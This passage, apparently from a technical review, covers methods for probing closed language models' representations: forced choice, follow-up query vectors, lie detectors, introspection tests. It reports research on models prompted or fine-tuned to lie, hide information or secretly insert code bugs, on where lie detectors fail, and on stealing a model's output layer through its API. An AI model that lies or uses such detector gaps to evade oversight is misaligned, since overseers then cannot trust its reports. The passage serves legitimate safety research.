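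Schiekiera and colleagues describe forced choice as recovering roughly 58% of the consensus's alignment with the model. That figure is the ratio of the two correlations, so forced choice explains about a third as much variance as the consensus does.

Of the five words closest to a cue in the hidden states, on average one is also among the five closest according to forced choice. The consensus identifies about half of those five hidden-state neighbours.

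### How much the choices add

The consensus is a demanding baseline because researchers can compute it from open-weight models without querying the closed model. The closed model's own choices are worth collecting only if they contain information that the consensus lacks.

Schiekiera and colleagues used ridge regression, which discourages large weights, to predict the hidden-state similarity of two words from five other measures of their similarity: FastText, BERT, the consensus, forced choice and free association. They trained the regression on pairs drawn from 4,000 of the words and tested it on all 499,500 pairs among the other 1,000. Because no test word appeared in any training pair, the regression could not succeed by memorising particular words.

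FastText, BERT and the consensus together predicted the test pairs with an R² of 0.569. Adding forced choice raised R² by 0.022, and adding free association instead raised it by 0.002. With all five predictors, R² was 0.587.

These figures don't quite fit together. The full model beats the baseline by 0.018, which is less than the reported gain from adding forced choice alone. An extra predictor can worsen predictions on new data, but free association helped slightly when it was the only addition. In a second analysis, which did not subtract the average vector, the mismatch is reversed. Forced choice added 0.004 and free association added nothing, yet the full model raised R² by 0.010, from 0.493 to 0.503. The averages may cover slightly different sets of conditions. In both analyses, behaviour adds at most one or two percentage points on average, or between 2% and 5% of the variance that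 the baseline left unexplained.

Some gains were larger than the average. For Gemma-2-9B, with hidden states averaged over sentences, the behavioural predictors raised R² by 0.159. The consensus correlated least with the model's geometry under this extraction method, at 0.57 against about 0.8 for the others, which left more for the behavioural predictors to explain.

Forced choices differ a great deal between models. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a word's similarities to 1,000 other words. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These differences may not reflect the models' hidden-state geometry. For example, a model that chooses less consistently could have lower cosines throughout, and the classifier could learn to recognise that. The regression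 is better evidence on this point, and the gain there is small.

In a persona comparison, only the closed model's own answers can reveal a change, because the other models' consensus stays the same unless they receive the persona too.

### Why forced choice works better

The two tasks collect almost equal numbers of responses, but free association spreads them over far more words. The average model used about 18,600 different words in free association, but only about 22 of them for any one cue. Most pairs of cues therefore share few responses or none. "Dog" may have a cosine similarity of 0 with both "truck" and "algebra", even if it is much closer to one of them in the hidden states.

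Forced choice makes the model compare words it would never have mentioned. If a list contains "truck", "algebra" and 14 other words unrelated to "dog", the model still has to choose two, and its choice gives some information about distant pairs. Every cue also has the same 5,000 columns in the raw table. Each candidate appears only once per cue, so every cell is 0 or 1, and the cosine of two rows measures how many choices the cues share. Two cues with 626 random choices each would share about 78, for a cosine of about 0.13, and related cues share more.

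This explanation fits the results for nearest neighbours. When Schiekiera and colleagues looked only at the five closest words, free association did nearly as well as forced choice, with an overlap of 0.18 against 0.20. For the 200 closest words, the overlap for forced choice rose to 0.29, while the overlap for free association was highest at five words. Free association may therefore be adequate for finding a word's closest associates, but not for mapping the whole vocabulary.

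The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, at 0.32 for words about cognition compared with 0.10 for words about food. Forced choice also worked better for common words (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37). "Risk" is abstract and fairly common, so a fixed list was the right choice for the physician study. But the study should have used more than one cue, because one cue gives only a single row of the table for each persona.

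### The layer and the extraction prompt

The correlation of 0.43 is an average over conditions with widely different results. The correlation was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B when Schiekiera and colleagues took its hidden states from the forced-choice instructions, and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B when they averaged its hidden states over sentences.

Across all the models, forced choice correlated at 0.46 with hidden states from either set of task instructions, at 0.43 with those from the question about meaning, and at 0.35 with those averaged over sentences. Agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the layers with the three short prompts, and about 72% of the way through with averaging. Averaging mixes different senses of a word and different topics, whereas a short prompt presents the word in isolation and makes it the focus.

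Focusing the model on the word seems to matter more than matching the task. Hidden states predict forced choices just as well under the free-association instructions as under the forced-choice instructions. The short prompts also bring the hidden states closer to FastText, which has nothing to do with the task. These results don't show that the task instructions put the model into the state that produces its choices.

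For a closed model, nobody can say which internal geometry a table of choices reflects. The choices might match an early layer well and a late one badly, or match hidden states from one kind of prompt but not another.

The study is also correlational. Choices and hidden states might agree because both reflect which words occur together in the training data, even if the measured hidden states play no part in producing the choices. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest altering particular activations and checking whether the choices shift as predicted.

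In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this type on Llama-3.1-8B, using answer probabilities instead of choices. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states and the answer probabilities over all questions with the same answer. In both spaces the days formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gave most of its probability to the right day and much of the rest to the neighbouring days. They also found that the arrangement of the days in the hidden states affects the output. When they moved the hidden state along the loop from one day to another, the most likely answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, the answer jumped between days that are not adjacent.

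Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Some of this correlation is probably built in, because each pair of curves runs through the same concepts in the same order, and distance along any such curve grows with the number of steps. With straight-line distances between the hidden states, the correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.89. Cosines also ignore curvature, so Schiekiera and colleagues' method may miss some agreement that a better distance measure would find. But weekdays and letters have an obvious order, whereas it is much less clear what curve to fit through 5,000 assorted nouns.

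### Triplets and ratings

Psychologists often use a simpler choice with only three words. The person either picks the odd one out or decides which of two words is closer to the third. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses the easiest way to score odd-one-out answers, which is to give the two remaining words a similarity of 1 and both pairs with the rejected word a 0, then average over all trials.

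Ordinal embedding makes better use of sparse data. It gives each word a position in a space and adjusts the positions until they predict the answers. In the model that Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, use, the probability of judging word j closer than word k to word i is

f(D_ik − D_ij)

where D is the squared distance between two positions and f is an increasing function with f(0) = ½. The further k is from i compared with j, the more likely the choice of j. The number of judgments needed grows with n·d·log n, for n words in d dimensions. They collected 2,500 judgments for 46 words in two dimensions. In a larger study, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, estimated that 128 words in 30 dimensions would need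 at least 26,900, and collected 35,000 from each of 77 open-weight models.

An embedding can be tested by using it to predict judgments it was not fitted to. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports 75% accuracy on held-out human judgments about 30 words. People agreed with one another about as often, so higher accuracy could not be expected.

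Researchers have also collected triplet judgments from closed models. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments that people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 made about 1,854 objects. The embeddings for the two models had interpretable dimensions, such as whether something is related to animals, and strongly resembled the human ones. This resemblance does not show that the embeddings match the models' own hidden states.

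Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, came closer to making that comparison. They tested 32 open-weight models on 2,539 word triplets that people had already judged. They read each model's choices from its hidden states, by checking which of two words had the higher cosine similarity with the third. They also asked the instruction-tuned models to choose in words. The table shows how often each kind of choice agreed with the human majority, with the hidden-state choices taken from the best layer.

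| Model | Hidden states | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The smallest models answered no better than chance, although their hidden states matched human judgments about as well as those of larger models. Badly formatted answers were too rare to explain this. A small model's answers can therefore be a poor guide to its representations. The gap closes by 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is reassuring for anyone studying much larger closed models.

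However, a model's answers and its hidden states can match human choices equally often and still differ from each other. If both match the human majority on 82% of triplets, they could match each other on as few as 64%, since their errors might fall on different triplets. To settle this, Linhardt and colleagues would have to report how often each model's answers match the choices derived from its hidden states.

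A more direct approach is to ask models to rate similarity on a numerical scale. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four open-weight models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings reflected both closeness in size, on a roughly logarithmic scale, and edit distance, the number of digit changes, insertions or deletions needed to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are near neighbours. Together these two measures explained about 73% of the variance, while size alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. Probing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B revealed the same mixture. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect information inside the model, but not that the model used it.

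Marjieh and colleagues could also shift the ratings by changing the prompt. The share that edit distance alone explained fell to 16% when the prompt marked the digits as integers and rose to 31% when it marked them as text. In the triplet study with 46 round objects, models given neutral instructions grouped the objects mostly by kind, but an instruction to judge by size changed their choices. In both cases the instruction changed which features counted towards similarity. A persona prompt could do the same, for example by making a model compare words as a doctor would, without changing how it represents any of the words.

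### A small study of a closed model

Schiekiera and colleagues propose forced choice for studying closed models, but they validated it only on open-weight ones. The models they tested answered immediately, in at most ten tokens. GPT-6 Astra reasons before it answers and doesn't let users set the temperature, so it may reach its choices differently, and the randomness in those choices may also differ.

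The method is affordable with a smaller vocabulary. With 200 words, each cue has 199 candidates, which fit into 13 lists of 15 or 16, so the whole table takes 200 × 13 = 2,600 queries, or 5,200 to compare two personas. The full vocabulary of 5,000 words takes 1.565 million queries for each model. Marjieh and colleagues paid about $160 for a million ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at that rate 2,600 queries would cost about 40 cents. The actual cost would be higher because forced-choice prompts are longer, and considerably higher for a current model that writes out its reasoning.

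Forced choice also yields more comparisons per query than triplets do. Picking two words out of 16 implies that each of the two is closer to the cue than each of the 14 rejected words, which makes 28 comparisons. The 2,600 queries therefore yield up to about 73,000 comparisons, though these are not independent. Embedding 200 words in 30 dimensions would require about 46,000 triplets under the rule for ordinal embedding, and each triplet would need its own query.

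A small table is noisier than a large one because each of its rows contains only 26 choices, so one more or one fewer shared choice changes a cosine by about 0.04. The correlation of 0.43 comes from rows with 626 choices and may not hold for rows this short. Repeating the task with several new shuffles would reduce the noise and show how reliable the table is. The investigators could also run the same 200 words on Llama-3.1-8B and check how well the smaller table matches that model's hidden states before spending money on a closed model.

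## Using answer probabilities and follow-up questions as measurements

Unlike forced choice, which maps a whole vocabulary, another family of methods starts from a single answer. The investigator asks the model a question, follows its answer with a fixed list of yes/no questions, and records the probability of "yes" for each. The investigator then trains a simple predictor on many of these lists of probabilities to distinguish, for example, right answers from wrong ones. The replies to the yes/no questions don't have to be true, as long as they differ consistently between the two kinds of answer.

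### Self-query vectors

Sam and Finzi, in *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*, proposed the method in a 2024 workshop paper. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested it more widely. For a question x, the model's most likely answer a and a follow-up question q_j, they record

z_j = P(yes | x, a, q_j)

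where only "yes" and "no" count as possible replies. Suppose a model answers that aspirin lowers the risk of blood clots. The probability of "yes" might then be 0.92 for "Are you sure?", 0.10 for "Would you change your answer?" and 0.30 for "Can you create images?", so the vector begins (0.92, 0.10, 0.30). Each follow-up comes directly after the answer, with none of the others in the conversation.

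The list has about 50 questions. Sam and colleagues wrote a few themselves, and GPT-4 generated another 40, many of which have nothing to do with the answer, such as "Do you have a personality?" They also add the model's confidence before it answers and, on multiple-choice tasks, its probabilities for the options. Logistic regression then learns a weight β_j for each number and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is correct:

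p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ))

The score for such predictors is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares the full vector with a single follow-up ("Do you think your answer is correct?") and with a linear predictor trained on the model's hidden state. The hidden-state predictor is possible only for Llama-3-8B, whose weights are open.

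| Task | Llama: full vector | Llama: one question | Llama: hidden state | GPT-4o-mini: full vector | GPT-4o-mini: one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
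| DHate (hate speech) | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The method does best on factual questions to Llama. For GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, the other 50 or so numbers add nothing on Natural Questions. Sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree does slightly better there, at 0.70. The smaller training set for the GPT models doesn't explain this, because Llama-3-70B had the same 1,000 examples and reached 0.95. Some of Llama's high scores may have little to do with knowledge. On SQuAD, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a predictor could do well by detecting answers that are too long.

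Replies can predict correctness better than the hidden state, even though the model computes the replies from hidden states. This can happen because the comparison uses only one hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers, and a predictor with that many weights can easily fit noise when it has at most 5,000 training examples. Each follow-up also makes the model process its answer again. On the hate speech task, the hidden state predicts correctness much better, so it contains information about correctness that the 50 replies leave out.

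### What a good prediction shows

Sam and Finzi's workshop abstract describes using the reply probabilities "as the representation itself". The later paper still calls them representations, but treats them as abstract inputs to a predictor, not as explanations of the model's behaviour. The later description is safer because a high AUROC shows that the probabilities carry information correlated with some state of the model, such as whether its answer will be marked wrong, but not that they reproduce its hidden state.

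When a model answers a yes-or-no follow-up question, the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" is the dot product of the final hidden state with one fixed direction, the difference between the two words' unembeddings. Each question therefore measures the same direction in a different final state, and none of these is the state from which the model produced its original answer. Fifty such numbers leave much about the hidden states undetermined, and by the linear identifiability theorem even complete outputs would determine the final states only up to a linear map.

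In one test, Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about winds whispering through an ancient forest, and recorded the probability of "yes" after each. The unrelated sentences also predicted correctness to some extent, though usually less well than real follow-ups. So it would be a mistake to read the weight on "Do you have a personality?" as a finding about personality.

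Sam and colleagues also used the vectors to detect system prompts, which is close to a persona comparison. They gave GPT models three helpful instructions and three harmful ones. One of the harmful ones, "You are a harmful AI system", cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on BoolQ from 87% to 32%. A classifier distinguished the helpful prompts from the harmful ones with 87% accuracy for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy was at least 99% when the instruction was to secretly put bugs into code. It could barely distinguish GPT-4o-mini with no system prompt from the same model told to be "a helpful and cautious assistant", with 54% accuracy.

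Such success doesn't show which of a persona's possible effects the classifier detected. One of the harmful prompts told the model to answer wrongly "with high confidence", and a model just following that instruction would answer "yes" to "Are you confident in your answer?" A physician persona might raise the probability of "yes" for "Do you use personal experiences in your responses?" because a physician would answer that way. The classifier could then identify the persona perfectly even if the model's representation of "risk" were the same under both prompts.

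The vectors can also reflect differences that are not conceptual. On SQuAD, a classifier using them distinguished Llama models running at 16-bit precision from the same models at 32-bit precision, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99, although the weights differ only by rounding. Surprisingly, this difference was easier to detect than an instruction to be cautious, but the two tests used different models and tasks. The classifier may have detected an artefact of how the software computed the probabilities.

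Training a predictor in one condition and testing it in another is more informative. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier to tell GPT-3.5 from GPT-4o-mini without a system prompt, and it was still right 98% of the time when both models had the cautious prompt. In the physician study, the investigators could train a predictor of correctness on the default assistant and test it on the physician persona. If it failed, they would know that the persona had changed how replies relate to accuracy, but not whether it had changed the replies or the knowledge behind them.

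### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Batteries of follow-up questions were first used to detect lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. They instructed GPT-3.5 to lie or to be honest, then asked it the same 48 questions after each answer. Of these, 24 concerned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 had no clear answer, including one in a made-up language. A logistic regression on the yes/no replies separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly.

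They then applied the same detector, without retraining, to other situations. It reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on four versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned to lie, and 0.76 on role-plays in which a lie would help, such as selling a dog from an unhealthy breed. It did worse than chance, at 0.42, when the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion.

In *I don't find the lie detection results that surprising* (2023), JanB, a co-author of the study, gave simpler explanations for much of this. Models that have just lied are more likely to lie again and to claim that lying is acceptable. Nonsense questions may work because the normal reply is "no" and a lying model reverses it, though JanB noted that questions without an obvious normal reply seemed to work too.

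JanB also gave an example of how a reply can be informative even when it is nearly always the same. When asked whether its previous statement was accurate, a lying model answered "yes" 73% of the time and an honest one 95%. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of honesty by only 0.95/0.73, or 1.3, although JanB called it strong evidence. A "no" is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.27/0.05, or 5.4.

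Probabilities preserve such differences better than one-word answers do. When Pacchiardi and colleagues used differences in log probability instead of yes/no replies, the score for the questions about lying rose from 0.71 to 0.85 on the role-plays. For models that lied about only one topic, the score for the questions with no clear answer rose from 0.55 to 0.99.

The detector seems to measure a tendency to lie more than the lie itself. Its score had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model lied in its next replies. It gave a false alarm when the prompt contained an instruction to lie but no lie yet, and it missed lies when a later instruction told the model to be truthful from then on. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer another example, but its printed numbers contradict this pattern, perhaps because someone swapped two labels. The detector gave a 76% chance of further lying after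 one instruction to stop and 17% after another, yet the model lied 1% of the time after the first and 28% after the second.

Later tests were less favourable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retrained the detector separately for each model they studied, using log probabilities. Across 31 open-weight models, it was better at detecting lies induced by a prompt when the model was more capable. They then trained versions of two Qwen models to hide specific information. One version, for example, treated the user as female when translating into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these versions, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers that the detector classifies correctly, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing.

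The AUROC is a better guide than balanced accuracy to how much signal remained, because balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set theirs so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies. If scores shift between settings, nearly all of them can fall on one side of the cut-off. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already warned that different settings might need different cut-offs.

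Training was not the only cause of the drop, since the detector was again close to chance when Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the gender behaviour in the original models. A detector that measures a general tendency to lie might well miss a model that lies about only one thing, but this can't fully explain the result, because the 2023 detector did well on lies about a single topic. Lack of internal access was probably not the main problem, since giving the classifier hidden states from the follow-up questions instead of probabilities lowered its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies from 0.81 to 0.76.

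Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had similar trouble with detectors they fine-tuned on lies from open models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat ones that were only prompted. A persona also creates an unfamiliar case. Cooney and colleagues note that a role-play prompt may even make a model adopt the false belief. Its answer would then not be a lie, and a detector should not flag it.

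### Probabilities and stated judgements

An investigator can test which word a model predicts next by giving it the start of a sentence and reading the probability of each continuation, or by asking it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" should be more probable than "is". For the second method, Hu and Levy quote the phrase in a prompt and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

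The two results can differ without contradiction because the model is processing two different texts. After the bare phrase, the model uses its final hidden state to predict a verb. After the question, it uses its final hidden state to predict a reply about a verb, which requires it to find the relevant information and report it. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but training doesn't guarantee that.

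Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In four experiments, the models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judged whether a single sentence was good English, and chose the better of two sentences. Each experiment compared direct probabilities with three ways of asking. Direct probabilities were nearly always at least as accurate as asking, with a few exceptions such as the larger GPT models on plausible endings. The results of the two methods generally correlated less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Asking about two sentences together gave better results than asking about one at a time, which is another reason to use forced choice.

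They conclude that a wrong stated judgement doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The same caution applies to differences between personas. Suppose a model, asked which word best completes "Surgery always carries some", says "danger" as an assistant and "complication" as a physician. If its direct probabilities for the two words are the same under both prompts, the persona has changed only the model's stated answer. If the direct probabilities also differ, the persona affects more than answers to explicit questions, but the difference could still be only in vocabulary.

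Hu and Levy could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't return token probabilities for chat models at the time. Their results therefore don't show how large the gap is in current models, which are much better at following instructions. Direct readings are also harder to take from a chat model because it is trained to reply to a message rather than continue it.

### What probabilities reveal about the final layer

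Probabilities also reveal something about how the model is built. Every logit is a linear function of the final hidden state, so the output layer leaves a pattern in the numbers an interface returns. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary access to recover the whole output layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width of the hidden state and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

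This is the most exact knowledge anyone has gained about the inside of a closed model from its outputs, but it reveals little about concepts. The recovery covers only the last step of the computation, and only "up to symmetries", meaning changes to the layer that leave the outputs the same. Knowing the width of a model's hidden states doesn't show where those states represent a concept such as "risk".

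Providers have a reason to restrict access to probabilities, since they want to protect commercial secrets, and Carlini and colleagues discuss possible defences. OpenAI had already begun to limit access before Carlini and colleagues' paper appeared. Hu and Levy report that in 2023 it stopped letting users of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct look up the log probability of a token of their choice. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, so investigators have to estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly.

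### The cost of sampling

If the true probability of "yes" is p and the investigator collects n independent replies, the share of "yes" replies has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = .70 and n = 100, this is about .046. The investigator's 95% confidence interval would typically run from about .61 to .79, which is too wide to detect most effects of a mild persona. The number of replies per condition needed to tell two probabilities apart, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of success, is roughly

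n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling .70 from .75 takes about 1,250 replies under each persona, while telling .70 from .80 takes about 290. Detecting the smaller difference on each of 50 questions after a single answer would take 125,000 replies across two personas. Testing 50 questions at the 5% level would also produce two or three false positives on average, and correcting for this raises the number of replies needed per question under each persona from 1,250 to about 2,700.

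An investigator who wants an average needs fewer replies per question. One reply to each of 1,250 different questions gives an average "yes" rate with no more sampling error than 1,250 replies to one question, and it covers many more questions. Sampling error in each estimate can also matter less when a predictor combines many of them. Sam and colleagues found that replacing exact probabilities with sampled estimates lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 on one task, although they drew their samples from the probabilities that GPT-3.5's interface reported, not from new replies.

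Sampling is impractical for measuring the probabilities of rare words. A word with a probability of .001 will be absent from 100 replies about 90% of the time, and estimating its probability to within a tenth of its value takes around 100,000 replies. Sampling is therefore least useful for the measurements that would best constrain a model's final hidden states, because unlikely words carry much of the information about those states.

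With a model that reasons first, sampling also measures something different. The share of "yes" replies then estimates

P(yes) = Σ_r P(r) P(yes | r)

where r runs over the possible chains of reasoning. Suppose that 70% of these chains lead to a certain "yes" and the others to a certain "no". The estimate is .70, although the model was never undecided when it wrote its answer. If a persona moves the figure to .80, it may have changed how often the model takes one line of reasoning rather than how it judges the question once it has done so.

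## Asking the model to describe its own states

An investigator can also ask the model directly. In the physician study, the investigator would give the model its persona and ask, "Has your understanding of risk changed?" A self-report is evidence about a representation only if it is true and depends on that representation, whereas replies to a battery of follow-up questions can be useful even when they are false.

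### Two conditions

Suppose the model answers, "As a physician, I think of risk as the probability of a complication." This may be true, but anyone who had read the persona prompt could have written it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a report introspective. One is privileged access, meaning the report depends on something in the hidden states that nobody could work out from the input alone.

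The other requirement is second-order computation, meaning that the report has to come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my answer was a guess". Using hidden states is not enough, since every layer of a language model does that. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as positive, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length. The rule could be very accurate, and it has privileged access, but it responds to the hidden state without representing anything about it.

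For someone studying concepts, privileged access matters more than second-order computation, because a reliable report about "risk" would be useful however the model produced it. Second-order computation matters when the investigator wants to trust answers that they cannot check. Without it, the model's success at reporting one kind of change is no reason to trust its reports of another.

### Describing a trained policy

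Some of the best evidence that self-reports can be accurate comes from training a model to behave in a new way and then asking it about that behaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, wrote 500 multiple-choice questions, such as a choice between a guaranteed $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to always pick the riskier option. The training examples never used words like "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained to pick the safer option always answered "cautious".

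Nobody could predict these answers from the question alone, so they depend on what fine-tuning changed inside the model. But fine-tuning on risky choices may have made risk-seeking words more likely in general, without the model examining its policy. The model also became more inclined to describe other people, including "my friend Lucy", as risk-seeking, although this effect was weaker. That somewhat supports the more general explanation. Adding examples in which other people chose normally almost eliminated the effect, even for people who did not appear in the examples.

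In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for more precise self-reports. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each character's choices depended on five attributes, such as ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and +100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from its new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them.

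The models' reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters left out of that training. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

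The extra training also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of privileged access because the weights are no longer random, and another model could also guess what Valjean would like.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact like "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves without examining how it makes a choice. Singh and colleagues add that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate how much weight it gives each attribute, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured those weights. The model's self-report saves effort, but an outsider could get the same information without it.

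### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by comparing two models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as "What would be the second character of your response?" for a given prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested both on types of prompt neither had seen in training. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

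Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so the advantage in self-prediction doesn't come from one model being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further fine-tuning. They did not retrain it to make predictions, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

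These abilities are narrow. The models predicted the main character's name in a story they would write, and the length of their response, no better than a simple guess. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy, against 76.5% for GPT-4o). Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate the answer internally and then report the requested property, which would work for one word but not for a whole story. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as second-order computation.

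*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict its own answers better than another model does only because the two had different training data or learning tendencies. Suppose both models make their predictions by estimating how a typical model would continue a sentence. Each would still predict itself best, because the same estimate also shapes its own answers. A self-prediction advantage is therefore stronger evidence of introspection when the two models are more alike.

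### Detecting an injected concept

Anthropic has tested self-reports more directly, because it can alter the hidden states of its own models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its processing, then added a steering vector for a concept on some trials but not others. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. When the vector was added at a suitable layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

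Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and to do so internally, without the model inferring the state from its earlier output. The injection experiment addresses all three requirements. Claude reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the state internally as a state, which is much like Singh and colleagues' second condition, but has only indirect evidence that it does. Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm and that the details Claude adds, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be invented.

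In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. Claude normally described the word as an accident, but described it as intended if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before that point. The text was the same both times, so the difference must come from the hidden states. A simple explanation is that Claude describes surprising words as accidents, and the injection made "bread" less surprising.

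*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar detection in open-weight models, with no false alarms under several differently worded prompts. In Gemma 3 27B, one group of internal features responds to the injection and suppresses another group that otherwise produces the answer "No". This mechanism is absent before post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A closed model may therefore deny noticing anything only because it has learned to deny having internal states.

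### Classifiers that see only the input

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of evidence for introspection. In the first, the experimenter derives a label from a model's hidden states and asks the model to predict it. Ji-An and colleagues, for example, took sentences about right and wrong conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and labelled each one by where its hidden state fell along some direction. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

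But labels that come from hidden states may still be predictable from the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them. For labels based on the direction along which the hidden states vary most, these classifiers matched or beat the model at predicting them.

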